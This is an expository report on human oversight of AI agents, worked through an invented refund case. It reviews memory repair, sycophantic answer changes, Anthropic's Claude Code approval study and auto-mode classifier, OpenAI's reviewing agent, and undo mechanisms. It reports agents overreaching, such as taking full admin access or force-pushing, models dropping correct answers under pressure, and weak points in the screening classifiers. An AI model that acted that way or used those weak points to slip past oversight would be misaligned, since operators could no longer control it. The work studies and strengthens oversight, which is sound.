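The simplest way to revise an agent's work is to rerun every step after the corrected one. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this when it tests whether changing a step would have prevented a failure. Nobody has to decide which later steps the correction affects, but the rerun can repeat a lot of good work. *MemShift* (2026) notes that software build systems benefit from marking outdated parts because rebuilding them always gives the same result. An agent, however, may write a different plan the second time, so someone needs to check what else changed.

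*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective method. It traces the effects of a faulty memory, keeps conclusions that have other support and reruns only the affected steps needed for the answer. In 150 constructed cases, it produced the right answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model selected what to repair, was right 77.3% of the time and used more model calls.

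The selective method was worse at preventing the failure from happening again. When the researchers reused the repaired memory, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. The method keeps a conclusion if any unaffected source supports part of it, so a travel plan that specifies a destination and a budget could survive because one source confirms the destination, even if the budget is wrong. The method also works only after someone has identified the faulty memory, and it can't undo effects in outside systems.

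Software can also revise too much. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a traveller whose itinerary isn't invalidated by a later conversation about trains, though a confirmed change of destination can invalidate recommendations for the old destination. Two records can share a topic without one depending on the other. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) therefore recommends letting users correct the recorded dependencies as well as the memories. If the wholesaler's software had mistakenly linked the customers' addresses to reading B, the employee could remove the link.

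### Taking part while the agent works

People may hesitate to correct an agent if they can't predict what else will change. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel. Most of the researchers were at the University of Southern California, and one was at Microsoft.

Eight people first tried a prototype that paused after each step and let them correct that step in plain language. They used it to work out what a food warehouse needed to order. All eight found it useful to correct individual steps, but five hesitated to do so because they didn't know how later steps would change. The prototype also gave participants no way to go back or compare alternatives.

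Pista therefore creates a new branch when a correction affects later steps. It regenerates those steps and keeps the original version, so the user can switch between the two. At each step, it shows the formula it applied and the data the formula used. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can review the formula instead of 500 highlighted changes. For the refunds, an agent would similarly show its selection rule and keep two branches, one with 460 refunds and one with 412.

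In the second study, 16 people each did two five-part financial spreadsheet tasks, one with Pista and one with an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarised them.

| Measure | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task parts completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of an instruction | 12.9 words | 27.6 words |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

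Participants understood the agent's work better with Pista and felt more in control. Fifteen of the 16 used the branches, and 12 said they felt more ownership of the result with Pista. They also gave Pista fewer instructions than the ordinary agent, which received an average of 4. The paper reports two different averages for Pista, 3.18 and 2.19. The differences in explanations and instruction length were statistically significant.

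The results don't show that taking part made the spreadsheets more accurate, since the completion rates were almost equal. The count of detected problems includes some that the software pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues argue that participants caught errors they would have missed in a final review, but their evidence is partly what participants said afterwards. One participant trusted Pista enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which could be dangerous if the agent's steps looked sensible but were wrong. Most participants were graduate students, and all but a few used AI frequently, so other people might find the process harder.

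### When the agent gives way too easily

The reviewer can be wrong too. Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager says that 30 of the refunds in the corrected batch of 412 are also for repeat orders. The orders database shows that each of those customers has one order and two settled charges. If the agent simply agrees, those 30 customers won't get the 1,050 dollars the company owes them.

Researchers test how models respond to being challenged by asking a question and then disputing the answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a simulated user gives a conflicting argument, while other tests use only the question "Are you sure?". Models often change correct answers under this pressure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tried 11 wordings of the challenge and found that more aggressive ones made models more likely to agree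 with the user.

An agent that changes its answer can be correcting a mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive changes, from right to wrong, from progressive ones, from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test that counted both as sycophancy, because it would penalise a model for accepting a valid correction. An agent that never changed its answer would do well on that test, even though it would ignore the employee when she was right about the 48 repeat orders.

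In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often four small open models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones on multiple-choice questions after a user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when its replies were limited to 96 tokens and 43.2% when the limit was 1,024. It also abandoned more of its right answers with the longer limit, 13.6% compared with 8.4%. Overall, the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with the shorter limit, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised it by 5.7 points with the longer one.

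Whether such a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k.

Expressing vague doubt about an agent's answers improves its accuracy only when its initial accuracy is below c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of correct answers it changes to wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this limit is about 76%, above its initial accuracy of 66%. A model with the same c and k that was right 90% of the time would lose about 8 percentage points. Vague doubts therefore become more harmful as an agent becomes more reliable, unless it also gets better at keeping its correct answers.

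Vague challenges did worse in *Not One Belief* (2026), which found that challenges without evidence turned correct answers into wrong ones and didn't fix answers that were already wrong. Both studies support giving the agent something specific to check. "Look at the order numbers" is more useful than "are you sure?" because the agent can compare the claim with the database. Neither result shows how a current, larger model would behave when a manager challenges a batch of refunds.

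A model can also concede in its reply without changing its answer. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. The reviewer therefore needs to check the new list instead of relying on the reply.

#### How an agent can object

Instructing a model not to change its answer without a reason may not be enough. Lee gave Qwen3-4B this instruction, and it had no measurable effect in a test with short replies. The wholesaler could instead require the agent's software to look up the relevant records before accepting a factual correction. When the manager challenges the 30 refunds, the agent would then reply, "Each of these customers has one order number and two settled charges. If we leave them out, we keep 1,050 dollars that we owe. Should I still remove these refunds?"

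The agent should also include any evidence that supports the manager's view. Mirsky and colleagues warn that someone can steer a decision by choosing what to disclose, even if every statement is true. If two of the 30 orders have unusual delivery records, the manager needs to know that before answering.

While the manager considers the question, the agent can prepare the other 382 refunds for approval. If the manager confirms the decision, the agent should leave the 30 out and record its objection. The mandate might also let it refer the dispute to the head of finance once. The agent shouldn't send those 30 refunds anyway or keep asking different managers until one agrees. It can still decline an action it has evidence against.

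The agent's notes should separate the manager's decision from the facts. If the agent saved "these 30 customers were not charged twice", next month's run would start from a false statement. It could instead record that finance excluded the 30 refunds and that the orders database shows two settled charges for each order. The decision would still stand, and anyone who reviewed it later could see the reason to reconsider.

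## How often reviewers catch errors, and how to improve it

People who approve an agent's actions one by one notice few of its mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where the coding agent asked permission before running commands. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals.

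Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic built to replace most permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from the totals:

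| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using the check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

People also did worse as the prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, people who clicked through quickly may have made up more of the late group.

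### How far the result reaches

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

The testers lost nothing if they approved a destructive command, whereas a developer working on her own company's database might read more carefully. The experiment doesn't show how much difference this would make.

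It also measured only how often the check missed commands it should have blocked. Software that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, so the 89% means little without the share of harmless commands that the check blocks, which Anthropic measured separately.

The experiment's biggest limitation for the invented refund case is the type of error it tested. The testers faced obviously dangerous commands, but the 48 extra refunds look like all the others, and the manager has to know about repeat orders to spot the problem. People who overlook a dangerous command may well overlook a plausible refund, but the experiment didn't test misreadings.

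### Approval rates in ordinary use

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 5 commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of all commands. The 97% is worrying mainly because the testers in the experiment approved about 86% of the dangerous commands.

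Many users have stopped reviewing commands at all. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't prove that they judge them better, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. A user might reject a sound plan to add a detail or because she has changed her mind. In the planning experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, most people trusted the flawed plans.

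Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which aren't typical.

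### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code checked an agent's actions as of March 2026. Most actions skip the check. The agent can read files, search, and edit files within the project without it, since these actions either change nothing or are easy to review later. For everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, a classifier (a second language model) decides whether to allow or block each action.

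The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that "the user already approved this". It also removes the results that tools return, because they may contain text from strangers. The classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted when Anthropic left this material in. Removing the user's messages as well made it catch more of those actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

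The classifier decides in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. The second stage allows most of the harmless actions that the first one blocked, but it also allows some dangerous ones.

| Test | Error after the first stage | Error after both stages |
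|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 simulated data leaks: dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overreaching if the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorised. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

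When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, so a wrongly blocked action usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the person. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the person had requested.

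Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of simulated attacks before Anthropic's changes and 7% after. Many more people now depend on the classifier. By November 12, 2026, the mode that uses it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

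#### Related consent

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but treated consent to something related as consent to the action itself. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user's request was about the same code, but it didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

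The classifier's instructions already treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. They give the example that a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. This rule is hard to apply because people rarely name every action they want. Requiring explicit permission each time would block a lot of work that users expect the agent to do, so the classifier has to judge what the user has implicitly allowed, and it tends to stop checking once it finds something that resembles permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

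Sub-agents make the problem worse. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so any task the main agent invents looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the main agent hands over the work, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

If the wholesaler used such a check, the classifier would receive the employee's words, the database query and the 460 refund calls, but not the query's results. It might allow the whole batch because she asked for refunds, or block it because she never named these customers. Either way, it couldn't pick out the 48 repeat orders, because the order numbers are in the query results.

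Anthropic's advice reflects these limits. Anthropic describes the check as a large improvement for people who had switched off their prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August, after the tester study, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The testers' approvals fit this description, although boredom could produce the same result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites studies in which people treated an AI system's suggestions as strong guidelines and didn't look for more information. It also cites studies of the opposite error, in which people ignored useful suggestions because they disliked automation. Reviewers can therefore also do damage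 by refusing too much.

The paper combines 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its main comparison is between people working with AI and whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse. It did better than people working without AI.

In October 2026, the same researchers published an update covering 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them different from the earlier ones (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The table gives both sets of results as Hedges' g, the measure of difference that the trace-interface study also used, with 95% confidence intervals.

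| People working with AI, compared with | 106 experiments (2024) | 420 papers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In the update, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Few of the experiments tested the AI alone, so the second row of the 2026 column uses 171 of the 1,955 comparisons.

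Someone deciding whether to add a checkpoint also needs to know whether the agent's work is better with a reviewer than without one. The closest evidence is in the 2024 paper, which groups the experiments by whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

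One of the experiments shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

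These experiments differ from agent oversight in important ways. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 paper, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice, whereas an agent's reviewer usually allows or stops an action the agent has already chosen. Average scores can also hide rare but disastrous mistakes.

Still, the split by ability helps in deciding what to ask a reviewer. The wholesaler's employee would be slower and less accurate than the agent at searching thousands of charges, so asking her to recheck the list would waste her time. But she knows better than any agent what she meant by "charged twice", so it makes more sense to ask her that.

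### Four conditions of effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person into the process isn't enough, and name four things that a person overseeing an agent needs. In the refund case they would look like this:

| Condition | What it involves | For the finance manager |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls do | Knowing that a query for equal charges can pick up repeat orders |
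| Observation | Being able to see and interpret its steps, assumptions and sources | Seeing the selection rule and the 48 disputed pairs |
| Control | Limiting its tools and data, requiring approval, forbidding some actions | Setting the caps and deciding which batches need approval |
| Intervention | Pausing, redirecting, revising, reversing or stopping its work in time | Holding the batch before the first payment |

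Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. In the agent systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, and less into knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to convenience, since a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, and partly to a market that rewards agents for finishing work smoothly.

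Anthropic's testers could read the command and refuse it. They were working in someone else's test environment, so they may have known little about what the command would affect.

These conditions are still needed when an agent becomes more reliable. Passi and Singh point out that an agent can be harder to oversee when it is nearly always right, because the reviewer grows complacent and failures become harder to notice. In the checkpoint rule, the chance of an error and the chance of catching it would then both fall, and if each halved, a review would save a quarter as much as before.

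### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Fewer and larger decisions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 agent systems and finds that most ask people to approve single commands or calls. In Anthropic's data on use of its models through its programming interface, a model estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Checking every step is harder in a long task, but a company would choose roughly the opposite pattern.

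A company can instead ask for one decision about a plan or a batch. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people take such decisions more seriously, though no study here compared one large decision with many small ones for the same work. A large decision also puts more at stake. If the finance manager approves the wrong batch, all 48 mistaken refunds go through at once. Each request should therefore cover only actions that follow from the same selection rule. A change to a customer's bank details, for example, should be a separate request.

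#### Automated screening

Automated screening leaves fewer decisions for people. OpenAI uses a version of it in its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands but can't reach the internet. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. With manual approval, a person would have had to review the other 720. Instead, they went to the reviewing agent, which denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other 3.

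The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of a set of invented overreaching actions. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it never examines what the coding agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against treating it as a guarantee. They don't report whether people make better decisions when 3 requests reach them than when 720 did.

Screening software can make better decisions if it has information about what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the tool behind the command was dangerous in one task and harmless in the other. Approvers that read only the text could not tell the two apart and blocked both alike. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not needless blocking, while using observed effects reduced both. With the paper's own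 system, Caper, approvers blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. For refunds, a similar approach would be to screen both the query and the list it returns.

#### Sending questions to the right expert

Risk and subject experts can review the cases that most need them. In *Where AI agents pay off*, McKinsey expects such experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. The evidence for this approach is indirect. In the 2024 paper, people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its results. In the 2026 update, crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) gained less from AI than other participants did. Neither paper tested a system that sends hard cases to experts.

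The evidence on dividing up the work is mixed too. Only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, their combined results beat both people alone and AI alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the update, some division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain this.

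Expert reviewers also need support from their organisation. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and knowledge to act on what they find. If the wholesaler asks the finance manager what the employee meant or whom the clerk has already repaid, the manager will have to guess.

#### Limits on time and workload

The drop from 17% to 5% is the best evidence here for limiting how many approvals one person handles in a row. If the finance manager approved the 460 refunds individually at 30 seconds each, the first 50 would take 25 minutes. The other 410 would be in the range where the testers did worst.

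A limit wouldn't be enough without the other remedies, because the testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The study doesn't show whether a break would have restored their attention, so a company that introduces breaks or rotates its reviewers should test whether the change helps.

### The cost of oversight

Human review can cost more than the AI being reviewed. McKinsey estimates that for an agent doing a customer-service task in banking, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of variable costs (those that rise with each run), and model usage fees make up 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving the amount of review would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the model's price would cut them by about an eighth at most.

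This is a consultancy's estimate for one kind of work, and it excludes fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. An agent can still save money when oversight costs are high. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams oversee the agents, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

Because reviews are expensive, a company has a reason to find out which ones are worth keeping. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests checking whether each review checkpoint catches material problems, changes what the agent does, or only adds delay. He would have people review actions that are hard to reverse, or where the value at risk, the effect on customers or the uncertainty is high. He also accepts that a bank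 may keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely step in, as long as it can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. The article doesn't report any measurements of how well checkpoints work.

### Testing a checkpoint with planted errors

A company can't learn its reviewers' catch rate from ordinary records, because the errors they miss may never come to light. It can plant errors instead, by mixing proposals that it knows to be wrong into the normal work, much as Anthropic's vendor did. The wholesaler could run such a test like this:

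1. Two people who don't review refunds prepare some wrong batches and some correct ones, and agree on the answers in advance.
2. They include different errors: a misread rule, customers who already have their money back, refunds of both charges, and a request from someone without authority.
3. The gateway marks every planted batch so that it can't pay anyone, even if the manager approves it.
4. The wholesaler tells its reviewers that it runs such tests but not when.
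5. It records the wrong batches they caught, the correct ones they refused, and the time they took.
6. It deletes the planted batches afterwards, so that they don't end up in the agent's notes.

The people preparing a planted batch may not agree that it is wrong, in which case a reviewer who approves it hasn't clearly made a mistake. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged whether an agent had authority to make each of 106 changes in simulated office work. They reached a clear majority for yes or no on only 78 of the changes, and that majority matched the test's official answer on 72 of those.

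The test must include correct batches because a reviewer who refused every batch would catch every error. Planted errors should also be rare. If every third batch were wrong, reviewers would probably look harder than they normally do, and the test would overstate their catch rate.

Small tests give imprecise answers. Suppose the manager catches 18 of 20 planted errors, or 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

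(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where r is the observed rate, n the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With r = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Catching all 20 would still leave the lower end at 84%. If the manager caught 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

Twenty planted errors may be enough to show whether a review is worth its cost. With the earlier refund figures, a ten-minute review costs 10 dollars and saves about 118 dollars on average if reviewers catch 70% of errors, or 163 dollars if they catch 97%. Twenty are too few to show whether a new screen has raised the catch rate from 80% to 90%.

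The formula also treats each planted error as a separate trial of equal difficulty. Twenty batches with the same repeat-order mistake would mainly measure whether the manager remembered the first one. A large sample doesn't fix this kind of problem. Anthropic's 1,053 testers give a narrow interval, from about 12% to 16%, but they were reviewing dangerous commands in a test environment, and the rate for refund batches in a finance department could be very different.

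### The refund review at the testers' rate

The earlier calculation for the wholesaler assumed that the finance manager would catch a misreading 60% of the time. If the manager did only as well as Anthropic's testers, the expected saving from one review would be

0.2 × 0.136 × 1,680 × 0.5,

or about 23 dollars. The review costs 10 dollars, so it is still worth doing, though the margin falls from 91 dollars to 13. The difference between the two catch rates is worth about 78 dollars per batch, which is the most the wholesaler should pay for a saved query, a better approval screen or anything else that would raise the manager from one rate to the other.

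A 10-dollar review costs more than it saves when the catch rate falls below about 6%. If the testers' rates applied to refunds, the review would save about 29 dollars at their early rate of 17%, but only 8.40 dollars at their rate after 50 prompts, which is just below the threshold. The same manager's review of the same batch would then be worth its cost at the start of the day but not after 50 other approvals.

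## Releasing actions in stages and undoing the wrong ones

At the testers' catch rate, the finance manager in the invented refund case would approve about six in seven mistaken batches, so the wholesaler also needs ways to limit the damage from approved mistakes. It can hold actions back, try them on a copy, release only a few at first, and plan how to undo the ones that go wrong.

### Holding an action back

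A mistake is easiest to fix before it leaves the company. The agent can write its apology emails as drafts and leave them unsent until the refunds have gone through. If someone finds the misreading before then, they can easily delete the 48 mistaken drafts.

A holding period does the same for payments. The wholesaler's gateway could hold an approved batch until 9 a.m. the next day, and finance or the employee could cancel it before then. The 412 customers owed money would wait a night for it. The delay only helps if someone checks the batch before it's released, so the gateway could send the employee the selection rule and a few borderline cases when the hold begins. An approval that expires after 30 minutes can't cover a payment the next morning, so the manager would have to approve a release time, and the gateway would still recheck the orders just before paying.

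The agent must be told that a held action hasn't happened yet, or it may report refunds that nobody has sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds emails and transfers and notifies the agent that they are queued. The agent can then continue with other steps.

The agent can work on a copy of internal records, files and code. A person then compares the copy with the original before applying the changes. Like a dry run, this can't show how customers or the payment provider will respond.

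### A small first batch

Suppose the manager approves all 460 refunds under reading B, and the gateway picks 20 at random to send first. The chance that none of the 20 is a repeat order is

412/460 × 411/459 × … × 393/441,

or about 10.5%. The first batch therefore contains at least one wrong refund about nine times in ten. On average it contains 20 × 48 ÷ 460, or 2.1 of them, so about 73 dollars goes out wrongly instead of 1,680.

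| First batch | Chance of at least one wrong refund | Average amount wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 refunds | 67% | 37 dollars |
| 20 refunds | 90% | 73 dollars |
| 50 refunds | Over 99% | 183 dollars |

The gateway has to select the batch at random. If it took the first 20 refunds from a list sorted by date, and most of the repeat orders came from a sale at the end of the month, the batch might include no repeat orders.

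The small batch helps only if someone checks those 20 refunds against the right rule. An agent that checked its own work under reading B would find nothing wrong, so a person has to look at the order numbers or the shipping records. The wholesaler can't rely on complaints either, because a customer who receives an unexpected $35 has little reason to report it.

A person could make the same check before the 20 refunds go out and lose nothing. Sending them can reveal problems that appear only in real use, such as closed cards. It makes sense to check the sample before sending it and the results afterward.

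Rare errors often don't show up in a small batch. If 5 of the 460 refunds were wrong, a random batch of 20 would include at least one of them only about 20% of the time.

### Stopping when the results look wrong

The gateway can also stop the run automatically if the results differ from a prediction that the wholesaler recorded beforehand. Whether this catches a mistake depends on the prediction. For example, "The provider will accept every refund" would hold under reading B, so the gateway would not stop the mistaken batch.

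A better prediction is that customers will still have paid once for every shipped order. A refund reduces the amount paid on an order charged twice from 70 dollars to 35, but on a repeat order it reduces the amount from 35 dollars to nothing, so the customer gets the goods for free. The gateway can check the balance after each refund and stop at the first failure. If it sends the refunds in a random sequence, it reaches the first repeat order at about the ninth refund on average, and the wholesaler loses 35 dollars.

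Finance could write this rule without noticing that "charged twice" is ambiguous, because the rule describes what any correction of a double charge should achieve. The gateway could test the expected balances in a dry run before paying anyone. The rule would need an exception for returned goods, where a balance of zero is correct.

Not every surprise should stop the run. One closed card among 412 refunds is ordinary, so the wholesaler might let the run continue until the provider has rejected 2% of the refunds, but stop it at the first order that ends up unpaid.

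### Reversal, compensation and effects that last

If a wrong action gets through, the possible remedy depends on what the action changed.

| Remedy | Example at the wholesaler | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Restore the orders database after a bad edit | Nothing of the edit, but the restoration may also remove later orders |
| Compensation | Ask a customer to pay back 35 dollars, or send a correction | The customer had the money for a while and may not return it |
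| None | An email showed one customer another's order, or the agent deleted the only copy of a record | The disclosure or the loss |

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, a 2026 paper on agent software, calls a change reversible if the software can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent copy. Edits inside a company's own database often qualify, but deleting a file from storage that another organisation controls doesn't.

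Compensation is weaker because it adds a second action and leaves the first in the record. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that other systems can see the original effect until the correction runs, and a customer could spend a mistaken refund before then. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that the correcting action needs its own permissions and can itself fail.

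A company should decide which remedy applies before it lets the agent act. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the company's policy classify each action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable. The agent then needs explicit authorisation for any non-compensable action. In the wholesaler's mandate, such actions would belong under "needs approval" or "forbidden", however small the sums.

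### Why outside services have no common undo

Within one database, software can group several changes into a transaction, which either completes or leaves no lasting change. But an agent's work often involves several organisations, and no single database controls them all. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight reservation then fails, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email.

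The usual substitute is a saga, which splits a job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order. This works only as far as each service offers a compensating step and reliably carries it out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* also notes that when several agents work at the same time, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

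The agent's record may not even show which steps happened. If a refund call times out, the provider may have paid the customer before the connection dropped. Wang and colleagues, whose study of long agent runs is discussed earlier, warn that retrying such a call without checking can create a duplicate refund. The software should treat the refund as uncertain until it has checked the provider's records. Some payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and pay only once.

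*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight faults of this kind. They include effects that remain after the agent abandons the job, and finished steps that depend on a provisional result that later disappears. An apology email announcing a refund that finance then cancels would be an example of the second. The paper also identifies four points where software can't offer a general guarantee if it can only call a tool and gets no further cooperation from the service behind it.

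### Research systems with an undo

Few researchers have measured how well agents recover. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption.

Atomix is one of the better-tested systems for undoing tool calls. It carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It buffers changes to local files, and it holds irreversible actions such as emails until the whole job is ready to settle.

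Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated retail tasks, giving each tool call a 30% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a lost reply. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or stray changes behind. With six alternatives, including ordinary sagas and no protection, it finished between 0% and 7%. A seventh alternative, which restored a checkpoint and replayed the run, reached 53%, too close to Atomix's result to tell the two apart. In a separate test of sending emails, which can't be undone, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

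The researchers set the fault rate high to stress the systems, so 57% isn't a forecast for normal use. With 30 tasks, the true figure under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 75%. The researchers also built their own versions of the alternatives. The email result depends on someone having classified each action correctly.

The more serious limit for the refund case is that Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. If all 460 refund calls ran without a technical fault, it would settle the 48 mistaken ones with the rest. However, a company can add its own check just before settlement, and the wholesaler could use this to apply its rule about paying once for each order.

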